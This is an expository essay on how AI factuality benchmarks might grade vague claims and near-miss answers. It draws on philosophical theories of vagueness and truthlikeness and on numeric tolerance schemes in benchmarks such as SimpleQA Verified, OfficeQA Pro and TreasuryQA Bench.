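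Edgington answers the sorites by saying that a valid argument can lose a little verity at each imperfect premise. The conclusion's verity can fall short of 1 by at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls. In an argument that goes from a town of 100,000 down to one of 999, a premise such as "It is not the case that a town of 60,000 is large and a town of 59,999 isn't" is false on just one reading, so its verity is 0.99. There are 100 such premises, one for each cut-off, and all the others have verity 1. The total shortfall is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough for the argument to go from a completely true starting point to a completely false conclusion.

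Keefe objects that people also believe the general premise, "If a town is large, then a town with one resident fewer is large too." On each of the 100 readings, this premise is false at some population, so its verity is 0, and we can't explain why it seems true by saying it is nearly true. Edgington regards the long argument with many separate steps as basic, but Keefe thinks people believe the general premise directly and accept the separate steps because of it.

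Keefe also doubts that people can judge verities well enough to reason with them. Someone's inclination to call a person tall may roughly track the verity of that simple claim, but their inclination to accept a compound claim can be badly wrong, as it is with the general premise. A grader who scores a compound vague claim by instinct could make the same mistake. Scoring the parts and working out how they are connected would be safer.

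### "Awake and not awake"

Williamson objects that degree theories can make a contradiction half true. If "He is awake" is true to degree 0.5 at some moment while someone is waking up, then "He is not awake" also has the value 0.5. Under the smaller-value rule, so does "He is awake and he is not awake", although a contradiction should have the value 0. Under the larger-value rule, "He is awake or he is not awake" also gets only 0.5.

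With Edgington's rule, the conditional verity of "He is not awake", given that he is awake, is 0:

0.5 × 0 = 0

The verity of the "or" claim is the sum of the verities of its two parts minus the verity of the "and" claim, so it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.

Smith has defended fuzzy logic against such objections, partly by pointing out that it has more than one rule for "and". A stricter rule adds the two values and subtracts 1, with 0 as the lowest possible result. "Awake and not awake" then gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the matching rule for "or" gives "awake or not awake" the value 1. But the stricter rule also gives "He is awake and he is awake" the value 0, even though this only repeats a half-true claim.

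| Rules | Awake and not awake | Awake or not awake | Awake and awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller and larger value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stricter fuzzy rules | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edgington's rules | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Smith also questions how far we can rely on the intuition about contradictions. People react differently to such sentences, and someone can know how to use "awake" without having a settled view about contradictions in borderline cases. One of Weatherson's examples gives this some support. It sounds acceptable for a person of borderline height to deny both being tall and not being tall, although this is a contradiction in ordinary logic. Weatherson explains why it sounds acceptable with Fine's idea that listeners hear "tall" as "definitely tall". If listeners misinterpret sentences in this way, how a sentence sounds is an uncertain guide to whether it is true.

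Weatherson nevertheless agrees with Williamson that contradictions are absolutely false, and gives up numerical degrees of truth instead. On his view, some claims are truer than others, but they don't all fall on a single scale. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" constrain the ordering, and together they yield classical logic. The drawback is that many borderline claims can't be compared. Elizabeth Harman gave an example in which France is only just a borderline case of being hexagonal and George Washington was very nearly a clear case of being honest. "George Washington is honest" then seems truer than "France is hexagonal", but on Weatherson's view neither has to be truer than the other.

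A benchmark that averages 0.6 for calling a town "large" with 0.8 for calling a politician "honest" assumes that both numbers measure the same thing. If Weatherson is right, a grader could rank towns by how true it is to call them large, but an average across different vague words would have no clear meaning.

### Treating readings as votes

A grader with 100 readings and one verdict to give has a problem much like that of a committee. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, make use of this similarity. They borrow methods from the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments into a collective one. Each reading marks every sentence true or false, and a rule turns these marks into an overall verdict. They ask which rules meet five conditions:

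- The rule works for every possible combination of marks.
- Whatever follows from sentences that are true overall is also true overall.
- If all the readings agree about everything, the overall verdict matches them.
- The verdict on a sentence depends only on how the readings mark that sentence.
- Every reading can make a difference in at least some circumstances.

Supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five conditions. If every sentence must also be either true or false, no rule meets them all. If we keep that requirement but drop the fifth condition, the only rules left are those that use a single reading to determine which sentences are true. List and colleagues call this a dictatorship and connect it with epistemicism, the view that one reading is correct even though nobody knows which. A grader who adopts one fixed threshold for "large" also relies on a single reading, but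 knows which one and has chosen it.

Majority voting would grade a claim true if 60 of 100 readings make it true, but it can produce inconsistent verdicts when a claim has more than one vague word. Suppose that "large" and "old" together have three readings. The town is both large and old on the first, large but not old on the second, and old but not large on the third. Two of the three readings make "The town is large" true and two make "The town is old" true, but only one makes "The town is large and old" true. Majority voting therefore grades the first two claims true and the third false, even though the first two together imply the third.

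A higher bar prevents this. With three sentences connected in this way, requiring more than two thirds of the readings always keeps the verdicts consistent, but requiring 60% does not. More complicated connections need an even higher bar. For a single vague word, however, List and colleagues suggest that a simple majority may be safe, because the readings can be ordered from most lenient to strictest. The middle reading then determines the result. With the 100 readings of "large", a majority vote is therefore the same as a single threshold of 51,000 residents.

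### Scoring "the town is large"

A grader has four main options for the claim "The town is large" when the town has 60,000 people. The table shows how each one treats the claim and the score it produces for a ten-claim answer in which seven of the other claims are clearly true and two are clearly false.

| Option | Verdict on "The town is large" | Share of the answer's claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
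| Rewrite as "has at least 50,000 residents" | True | 8 of 10 = 0.80 |
| Rewrite as "has at least 75,000 residents" | False | 7 of 10 = 0.70 |
| Add a "borderline" label | Borderline | 7 true, 2 false, 1 borderline |
| Score the share of readings | 0.6 | 7.6 of 10 = 0.76 |
| Drop the claim | None | 7 of 9 ≈ 0.78 |

Rewriting the claim with a numerical threshold gives a verdict that anyone can check. Smith's book contrasts the vague word "heavy" with "weighs over 20 kilograms", which has a definite boundary. The number is hard to choose because 60 of the 100 possible thresholds would make the claim true and the other 40 would make it false. The model can take the threshold into account if it appears in the question, but may lose a point for missing a standard it wasn't given if the grader adds one afterwards. This option works best when the question's purpose supplies a threshold, for example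 when a law or a statistical office defines a large town.

A "borderline" label shows that the difficulty comes from the word, not the population figure. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding a category between true and false only moves the sharp line, which now separates the true cases from the intermediate ones. On the strict supervaluationist standard, a town that is large on 99 of 100 readings of the word is still borderline. A grader could instead use the label only for claims that are true on, for example, 20 to 80 readings, but then claims true on 80 and 81 readings get different verdicts. The benchmark's designers also have to decide how many points "borderline" is worth before they can publish a single average.

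Scoring the share of readings keeps the most detail, but someone has to list the reasonable readings and decide how much each counts. If the 40 readings that require more than 60,000 residents each counted double, the score would fall from 0.6 to 60/140, or about 0.43. Asking 100 people whether the town is large is easier, but they may disagree for reasons other than how they read "large", such as carelessness or a mistaken idea of the town's population.

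A score of 0.6 from counting readings means that the claim is true on 60% of the readings. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 60% chance of being true, because the grader in this example already knows the population and all the readings. If a forecaster gives 100 predictions a probability of 0.6, about 60 should turn out true. But if 100 towns each count as large on 60% of the readings, no later result would show that 60 of the claims were true and 40 false, because all 100 are borderline in the same way.

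Iacona and Iaquinto therefore separate verity from credibility, which is how far someone should rationally accept a claim. The two have the same mathematical structure but can have different values. An epistemicist could turn the share of readings into a chance of being right, but only by also assuming that each of the 100 cut-offs is equally likely to be correct. Iacona and Iaquinto also discuss nihilists about vagueness, who say that no reading is correct and that a vague sentence has no truth value. On this view, the grader can't be right or wrong about a vague claim until someone makes it precise.

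Nihilists would therefore have reason to drop the claim, and so would a benchmark designer who only wants clear verdicts. Dropping it avoids an arbitrary decision, but the score then covers only the claims that were easy to judge. In the ten-claim answer, the score is 0.78 whether the town has 60,000 residents or 10,000, if the grader treats both as borderline. A model could also fill its answers with vague claims without lowering its score.

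### What benchmarks leave out

Designers of factuality benchmarks mostly avoid these choices by filtering out ambiguous questions, as Wei and colleagues did for SimpleQA. This makes the grades more reliable but doesn't test how well models use vague words. Asking for a town's population, for example, doesn't test whether a model would call a town of 3,000 large, describe two similar towns consistently, or recognise a borderline case and give the figure instead. Everyday answers contain many words like "large", "rare", "recent" and "safe", and a high score on filtered questions is weak evidence that a model uses them well.

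In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, rate statements for truth, indeterminacy and falsity on separate scales from 0 to 1. The approach comes from neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache developed and in which the three values don't have to add up to 1. Each model rated the vague statement, "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall," five times. The ratings averaged 0.562 for truth, 0.345 for indeterminacy and 0.242 for falsity. In 12 of the 20 ratings, the three values added up to more than 1.

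The most useful result for graders is that separate scales made it easier to tell an unknown fact from a vague word, at least for the two sentences compared. On separate scales, "The number of stars in the universe is even," which nobody can check, had an average indeterminacy of 0.865, compared with 0.345 for the sentence about John's height. When the prompt required the three values to add up to 1, the averages were 0.482 and 0.305.

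The sums above 1, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call "hyper-truth", are less informative. Three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 about 83% of the time, whereas Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache put the rate for random answers at 50%. The models' rates were below 83%, at 60% for the vague statement and 66% across all five types of statement. The prompt also told the models that the values need not add up to 1, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache accept that this partly explains the sums.

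The study used only one sentence of each type, and the vague one is a poor test because it contains an inference ("therefore") as well as a vague word. The prompt defined indeterminacy as the degree to which a truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain". An epistemicist who thinks the boundary of "tall" is unknown and a supervaluationist who thinks it is undetermined could both give John's height the same rating, so a model's rating can't show which kind of indeterminacy it reflects.

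## Measuring how close a false claim is to the truth

Precise claims raise a different problem from vague ones. If Alan is 179 cm tall, a grader may want to give "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" more credit than "Alan is exactly 120 cm tall". To do that, the grader needs a way to measure how far each false claim is from the truth.

Philosophers wanted to measure how close a false claim is to the truth so that they could make sense of scientific progress. Physicists once thought atoms had no parts. Later they thought atoms were made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and that these particles had no parts. That was also false, because protons and neutrons do have parts, but it was surely an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to three beliefs that many people hold together: science aims at the truth, it makes progress, and its theories are false or probably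 false. Anyone who accepts all three has to say that some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

### Popper's definition

Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by refuting its own theories, offered the first serious definition in the early 1960s. It uses a theory's consequences, meaning everything that follows from it logically. "It is cold and rainy", for example, has the consequences "It is rainy" and "It is cold or windy". On Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if:

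- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B
- A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks

Popper's definition works well for true theories. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "hot and rainy" is closer to the truth than "hot", because it has all the true consequences of "hot" and some extra ones. But Popper needed the definition for false theories, and in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that it fails for them.

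Suppose again that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is "cold, rainy and windy", and theory B is "cold, dry and still". A is wrong about one thing and B is wrong about all three, so A ought to be closer. The proof, which Oddie and Cevolani set out in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails* (2022), has two halves. The first shows that A's extra truths bring extra falsehoods with them:

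1. A has a true consequence that B lacks, "It is rainy".
2. A also has a false consequence, "It is cold".
3. A therefore has the consequence "It is cold and rainy", which is false because it isn't cold.
4. B doesn't have this consequence, because "It is rainy" doesn't follow from B.

A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks, which breaks the second condition. The other half shows that A can't avoid one of B's falsehoods without losing a truth:

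1. B has a false consequence that A lacks, "It is dry".
2. "If it is cold, it is dry" is true, because in classical logic an "if" sentence of this kind is true whenever its first part is false.
3. This sentence follows from B, because "It is dry" does.
4. It doesn't follow from A. If it did, "It is dry" would follow too, since A already has the consequence "It is cold".

A therefore lacks a true consequence that B has, which breaks the first condition.

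The argument works for any false theory, because every false theory has some false consequence that can take the place of "It is cold". In *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, Joseph Wayne Smith (1984) also credits John Harris with the result and states it generally, as the claim that one theory can be closer to the truth than another only if it contains no false sentences. In *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance*, Miller (1977) called Popper's theory vacuous.

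Counting a false claim's true and false consequences doesn't measure how close it is to the truth. If the weather is described by three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible kinds of weather and 256 possible claims, each allowing a different set of the eight. Any complete description of the weather implies 128 of these claims. If the description is false, 64 of them are true and 64 are false, whether it gets one feature wrong or all three.

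Popper also considered comparing theories by their true consequences alone, but by that measure, adding any claim to a false theory brings it closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "There are nine planets". A model scored this way could earn more credit for a wrong answer by adding false claims to it.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded to the proof by saying that science needs only an intuitive idea of closeness to the truth, not a precise definition. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) likewise defends a comparative notion that doesn't depend on a formula. That may be enough to say that one theory improved on another, but a grader needs a rule to decide whether a claim scores 0.6 or 0.7.

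### Counting errors

Tichý proposed a different approach in 1974, and Risto Hilpinen independently published a similar one in 1976. Both approaches start from how similar possible states of the world are to each other. The weather example has eight such states, and the distance between two of them is the number of features on which they differ. "Cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1 from the truth, and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3.

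Many claims leave some features open. "Hot", for example, allows four kinds of weather, at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the truth. Tichý, and later Graham Oddie, averaged these distances, which gives 1. Dividing the average by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a closeness score between 0 and 1.

| Claim | True or false | Average distance | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | true | 0 | 1 |
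| Hot and rainy | true | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Hot | true | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | false | 1 | 0.67 |
| Hot or rainy | true | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Hot or not hot | true | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold, dry and windy | false | 2 | 0.33 |
| Cold, dry and still | false | 3 | 0 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the average for "hot" as 1.3 and concludes that the false claim "hot, rainy and still" is closer to the truth. But the four distances average exactly 1, so the two claims tie.)

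The average gives half a point for each feature a claim leaves out. "Hot" earns a full point for temperature and half a point each for rain and wind, or 2 points out of 3. "Hot or not hot" gives no information about the weather but still gets half the points. A benchmark that used this measure without adjustment would give half marks for "I don't know".

### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Miller's main objection to this approach is that the order depends on the vocabulary. He defined two new weather words:

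- Weather is Minnesotan if it is hot and rainy, or neither. In other words, it is hot if and only if it is rainy.
- Weather is Arizonan if it is hot and windy, or neither. In other words, it is hot if and only if it is windy.

"Hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can describe all eight kinds of weather, just as "hot", "rainy" and "windy" can. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. "Cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", because it is rainy and windy but not hot.

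| Description in the original words | Errors | Description in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best of the three false descriptions of the weather has become the worst, although only the words have changed. Whether a description is true doesn't depend on vocabulary in this way.

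Logic alone doesn't make "rainy" a more basic word than "Minnesotan", because someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". Mapping Ignorance connects the problem to the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. Roughly, if every definable property counts equally, a swan is as similar to a duckling as one duckling is to another. People can only judge similarity by treating some properties as more important than others.

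### Three replies to Miller

One reply is that some properties really are more basic than others. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we learn which ones from developed science, and that the basic terms of the best physical theory are our best guess. But we may not know which properties are basic, and then we can't estimate closeness either. Suppose a forecaster learns only that it is raining. In the original vocabulary, "cold, rainy and windy" is now certain to contain one fewer error than "cold, dry and windy". But in Miller's vocabulary, the second description is closer to the truth if the weather is hot, rainy and windy.

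The reply can still work if there is evidence about which properties are basic, such as evidence about what causes what. This seems promising for the weather. Rain fills rivers whether or not it is hot, but it is hard to think of anything that weather causes by being Minnesotan. Other cases are less clear. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic quantities, and neither choice seems contrived.

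Tichý answered Miller differently, by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. He treated the distances between possibilities as part of their identity. "Hot, rainy and windy" is one step from "cold, rainy and windy", but their supposed translations are three steps apart, so at least one of the translations must be wrong. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two teams could watch the same sky and make corresponding guesses, yet one team's guess would be close to the truth as stated in its vocabulary and the other's would be far from the truth as stated in its own. Tichý's answer gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

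The third reply is to accept that closeness is relative to a question. If someone asks whether it was hot, whether it rained and whether it was windy, "cold, rainy and windy" gets more right than "cold, dry and still". But a researcher might want to know whether heat and rain went together that day, meaning that both were present or both were absent. "Cold, dry and still" implies that they did, which makes the weather Minnesotan. That is the right answer, and "cold, rainy and windy" gives the wrong one. The reversal is no longer puzzling, because the two people asked different questions.

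This is the best reply for a grader, since a benchmark always has a question. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to say that physics has come closer to the truth whatever question is asked, because some properties must then matter more than others regardless of the question. Truthlikeness is not the only concept with this need. Oddie (1996) pointed out that arguments just like Miller's would also undermine similarity in general, accuracy, and the fit between a theory and its data. Few people would give up all of these concepts just because predicates like "Minnesotan" can be defined.

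### Can a strong falsehood beat a weak truth?

Philosophers who followed Popper developed content accounts, on which closeness depends only on whether a claim is true and how much it rules out. These accounts handle near misses badly. "There are ten planets" and "There are ten billion planets" are both false and rule out about the same amount, so they must count as equally close to the truth. On likeness accounts, such as Tichý's, the first claim can be closer.

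The two approaches also differ on which claim is worst. The worst claim on a likeness account is "cold, dry and still", which gets everything wrong. On a typical content account, it is "cold or dry or still", which is the least informative false claim because it rules out only the actual weather.

Content accounts follow an attractive principle that a true claim gets closer to the truth as it becomes more informative. Average distance sometimes violates it. For example, "There are 8, 19 or 20 planets" and "There are 8 planets, or somewhere from 10 to 20" are both true, and the first is more informative because it leaves fewer options. But its wrong options are all far from 8, so its average distance is about 7.7, compared with 6.4 for the second. It's not obvious that violating the principle here is a mistake.

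Ilkka Niiniluoto's mixed measure keeps the principle. It averages the distance from the truth of the nearest possibility a claim allows and the sum of the distances of all the possibilities it allows. In the weather example, "cold and dry" gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3. The second claim counts as closer to the truth, although it differs from the first only by adding a third mistake. A grader who used this measure would reward a model for adding mistakes in this way.

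There may be no ideal compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* describes a 2007 theorem by Sjoerd Zwart and Maarten Franssen, who adapted Kenneth Arrow's famous result about voting to show that any apparent compromise between content and likeness gives in to one side. Their definitions of the two sides are questionable, since they exclude both Popper's original account and Tichý's averaging. Oddie's argument for averaging is more useful here. It rests on three principles:

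- If all the possibilities that a claim allows are equally far from the truth, the claim is that far from the truth too.
- Replacing one of these possibilities with a closer one never moves the claim further away.
- The effect of the replacement depends only on the two distances and on how many possibilities the claim allows.

If every possibility has equal weight, only averaging satisfies all three principles. But if an averaging measure also always ranks more informative truths closer to the truth, it cannot rank a falsehood closer than a true claim, even an empty one. Giving credit for near misses therefore requires giving up either the third principle or the rule that more informative truths are always closer.

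Popper's concern with true and false information can be kept with a different way of measuring them. In *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, Cevolani and Festa (2018) measured, for each basic feature, how much a claim raises or lowers the share of possibilities in which that feature is as it really is. They counted increases as true information and decreases as false, subtracted the false from the true, and proved that the result always ranks claims in the same order as Tichý and Oddie's average. Their measure still requires a list of basic features, so Miller's objection applies to it too.

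On the average measure, a strong falsehood can score higher than a weak truth. For example, "cold, rainy and windy" scores 0.67, while "hot or rainy" scores 0.61. The same is true on Niiniluoto's measure. Popper's and Hilpinen's accounts rule this out, which is hard to accept because it means "There are nine planets" is no closer to the truth than "There are zero or more planets".

A benchmark needn't always give the false answer more points, even if it is closer to the truth. A traveller who believes "cold, rainy and windy" will pack the wrong clothes for a hot day, while "hot or rainy" wouldn't mislead them about the temperature. Closeness measures how much of the truth an answer captures, but some users would rather have less information than a specific error.

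### A 2026 theory of partial truth

Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, proposes a score that looks more like a grading scheme. For a claim about a quantity, it starts from the gap between the claimed and measured values and divides it by a scale that the assessor chooses in advance:

score = 1 − |claimed value − measured value| / scale

If the gap is larger than the scale, the score is 0. Suppose two electrical components have measured resistances of 100 and 200 ohms, and a description gives them as 90 and 240. If we use each measured value as the scale for its claim, the two claims score 0.9 and 0.8. If the claims matter equally, the description scores their average, 0.85.

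Despite its name, the theory keeps the categories of true and false, and its score is only an estimate of how accurately a description represents the facts. Romero also distinguishes this score from truthlikeness, because it covers only the claims a description makes and doesn't measure the description's distance from the complete truth.

Adding correct but irrelevant claims to a report can raise an average of this kind. For example, a report that gives a resistance as 10 ohms when the measured value is 100 scores 0.1. If the report also gives nine exactly correct measurements of marks on the specimen holder, its unweighted average rises to 0.91. Romero proposes a weighted average instead, with each claim weighted by its relevance to a stated problem. If the problem is to predict the resistance, the nine measurements have weight 0 and the score stays at 0.1. However, many claims with small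 positive weights can still outweigh an important error.

The choice of scale can change a ranking. A rival description gives the two resistances from the first example as 98 and 250 ohms. With the original scales it scores 0.865 and beats the first description's 0.85. If the assessor instead divides both gaps by 200 ohms, the width of the range in which each component is meant to operate, the first description wins by 0.875 to 0.87. Both choices of scale are defensible. (Choosing a tolerance for a numerical answer raises a similar problem.)

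The score also depends on how the assessor divides a description into claims. "The second resistance is 240 ohms" means the same as "It is at least 240 ohms, and it is at most 240 ohms". The measured value is 200 ohms, so "at least 240" scores 0.8 and "at most 240" scores 1. Counting these as two claims raises the first description's score from 0.85 to 0.9, although the description still gives the same two resistances. This problem is similar to Miller's but milder, and Romero responds by requiring a fixed list of elementary claims for any comparison.

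Romero doesn't offer a general method for choosing the list, the scales or the weights, but recommends testing whether a ranking holds under other reasonable choices. The score also depends on the quality of the evidence. If a faulty instrument reads 110 when the real value is 100, a claim of 110 gets full marks, while a claim of 100 gets only 0.9 out of 1 if the scale spans 100 units. Similarly, a benchmark with a wrong gold answer would give the most credit to models that repeat the error.

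### What partial credit requires

A grader who wants to give credit for closeness has to state the question and list the respects that count before seeing any answers. "Was it hot, was it rainy and was it windy?" is specific enough to rule out a later switch to "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", but "What was the weather like?" is not. If some respects matter more than others, the list should include weights. Someone who chooses the respects or weights after seeing the answers can often find a set that favours the model they prefer.

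The grader must also decide how to score what an answer leaves out. Romero's average ignores omissions, Tichý and Oddie's average treats them as half right, and some benchmarks count them as errors. SimpleQA Verified, for example, counts an omission as an error when a model names only one of Barack Obama's two children. The table applies all three rules to the weather question, giving each respect equal weight.

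| Answer | Omissions ignored | Omissions half right | Omissions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cold, dry and still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | No score | 0.5 | 0 |

"Hot" ranks above "cold, rainy and windy" under the first rule, ties with it under the second and ranks below it under the third. The question and the respects are the same under all three, so if a benchmark publishes those but not its rule for omissions, readers can't tell why one model scored higher than another.

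An average is also unsuitable when a single error makes an answer useless. For example, a patient gains little from an answer that names the right drug but gets the dose badly wrong. Romero suggests reporting the lowest component score in such cases. A description that scores 1 and 0.4 in two respects has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 in both, but a lower minimum.

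## Setting tolerances for numbers and levels of detail

A tolerance is the range around a numeric gold answer within which a grader counts an answer as correct. If the gold answer is 100 and the tolerance is 1%, "101" is correct but "102" is not. This is a much cruder way to credit closeness than the measures philosophers have proposed, but it keeps a benchmark's verdicts yes-or-no. The choice of tolerance can change scores considerably.

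### From significant figures to ranges

In 2024, SimpleQA's grading instructions required a numeric answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer, so the tolerance depended on how the question writer wrote the number. If the gold answer is "120k" with two significant figures, "116k" passes because it rounds to 120k, although it is 3.3% too low. If the gold answer is 8,282, an answer of "8,283" fails with an error of about 0.01%.

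Zeros at the end of a number also cause a problem, because they may or may not be significant. One SimpleQA question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the gold answer is 200. A model replied that she could classify three per minute, or 180 per hour. That is correct if only the 2 in "200" is significant, because 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if the zeros are significant too. Haas and colleagues found this response while preparing SimpleQA Verified in 2025. They had a language model grade the same answers ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most.

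Their solution was to write an acceptable range into each numeric gold answer. They sorted the numeric answers into four groups:

| Type of gold answer | Accepted range | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of up to 50 things, and inherently exact values such as mathematical constants | Exact match | 89 (44%) |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000, such as lengths, areas and votes | About 1% either way | 84 (42%) |
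| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000, such as national budgets | About 5% either way | 12 (6%) |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | None, because the answer isn't a quantity | 16 (8%) |

The percentages are only approximate. For the length of a 1989 cycling race, the gold answer is 105 km and the accepted range is 103 to 107 km, almost 2% either way. A model that answered 103 km was marked correct, but a strict 1% tolerance would have excluded it. In the new grading instructions' example about citations, the gold answer is 120,000. A number that size belongs in the 5% group, which would give a range of 114,000 to 126,000, but the instructions give 118,000 to 122,000. An answer of "116k" is right under the 2024 rule and wrong under the 2025 example, so the new ranges aren't always more lenient.

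The allowed error also jumps at the boundaries between groups. If a grader applies the groups mechanically, a gold answer of 10,000 allows an error of 100, while a gold answer of 10,001 allows an error of 500.

Most published examples of changed verdicts involve small errors. One answer put the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 at 8,333, when the gold answer was 8,282. Another gave a chief justice's tenure as 1 year and 162 days, which was one day too long. Both verdicts changed from incorrect to correct.

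The most debatable example is a question about the "exact number" of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The gold answer is 2,111,578, and the accepted range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model answered that the exact number was 2,111,532, and the verdict on that answer also changed from incorrect to correct. The 46-visitor error hardly matters to someone who wants to know how busy the castle was, but the question asked for the exact number, and the model wrongly claimed to give it. The range would also accept an answer that was off by 100,000.

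### How much the tolerance changes a score

Haas and colleagues reported what happened to one model's score when they added the ranges. They used the F1-score, which combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly (a) with the share of its attempted questions that it answers correctly (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The F1-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model in their 2025 tests, rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Gemini attempted almost every question, so the increase corresponds to about 20 more correct answers. In the final results, GPT-5 and o3, the models in second and third place, were only 0.4 points apart. The team didn't report the effect of the ranges for other models, so it is unclear whether the ranges changed any rankings.

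The effect can be much larger on harder questions. Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeQA Pro*, asked 133 questions about figures in nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins. Almost all the answers are numbers, and the team measured how far off each one was as a percentage of the gold answer:

error = |answer − gold answer| / |gold answer| × 100

They then calculated accuracy with tolerances of 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. If the gold answer is 543 million, an answer of "543.1 million" has an error of about 0.02%, so it is wrong only with the 0% tolerance.

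Three leading models of early 2026 first answered from memory, without documents or web search. With a tolerance of 0%, GPT-5.4 got 0.8% of the questions right, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each got 2.3%. Loosening the tolerance to 5% raised the three models' scores to between 17% and 24%, about the same as the 18% that a Gemini agent scored with a tolerance of 0% when it could search all the bulletins.

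The exact scores are low partly because the team removed questions from the benchmark that earlier models could answer from memory. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues interpret the rise at 5% tolerance as a sign that the models can make reasonable rough estimates. Such estimates are useful to someone who wants a general idea of the national debt, but not to an accountant who needs the exact figure.

A benchmark can also give partial credit by combining several tolerances. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSmith*, did this while training a system that revises its own instructions and tools after it makes mistakes. They checked each answer against tolerances of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, and the score was the share of the five checks that it passed. With a gold answer of 543 million, the scores are:

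| Answer (millions) | Error | Checks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 543 | 0% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 543.1 | 0.02% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 545 | 0.4% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 560 | 3.1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 590 | 8.7% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 600 | 10.5% | 0 | 0 |

This score still has jumps, but crossing a boundary lowers it by only 0.2 points instead of a full point. The steps also cover unequal ranges of error. Going from an error of 0.05% to 0.5% lowers the score as much as going from 4% to 8%, so the score mostly distinguishes between small errors.

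Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 questions exactly and is more than 10% off on the rest. Model B answers 30 exactly, is off by 0.1% to 1% on another 40, and is more than 10% off on the last 30. With exact matching, A leads 50 to 30. With a 1% tolerance, B leads 70 to 50. The five-step score also puts B ahead, but only by 54 to 50, because each of B's 40 near misses earns 0.6.

SkillSmith used the graded score only to improve the system, and generally reported the system's accuracy with a tolerance of 0%. This makes sense because, during training, it helps to know whether a change brought an answer from 8% off to 0.5% off, even if both are wrong. A reader of the final results is more likely to want to know how often the system gets the right figure.

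### Close numbers from wrong sources

A small error doesn't always mean a model almost did the task correctly. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records. One question asks for the percentage change in net spending from the Census Bureau's salaries and expenses account between fiscal years 1979 and 1980.

The 1979 volume prints a subtotal of $50,521,194.74 for the account. This is a misprint, because the rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75. The 1980 figure is $55,134,857.17. The two possible calculations are:

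- with the corrected subtotal: (55,134,857.17 − 50,531,194.75) / 50,531,194.75 = 9.11%
- with the misprinted subtotal: (55,134,857.17 − 50,521,194.74) / 50,521,194.74 = 9.13%

The ten agents made three attempts each. They gave the right answer, 9.11%, in 17 of the 30 attempts and a wrong answer, 9.13%, in eight. The wrong answer is off by only 0.02 percentage points, about 0.2% of the gold answer. It would pass under a 1% tolerance and get 0.6 on the five-step score. But an agent that answers 9.13% has relied on a misprinted figure that the same page contradicts. Relying on a different misprint could have produced a much larger error.

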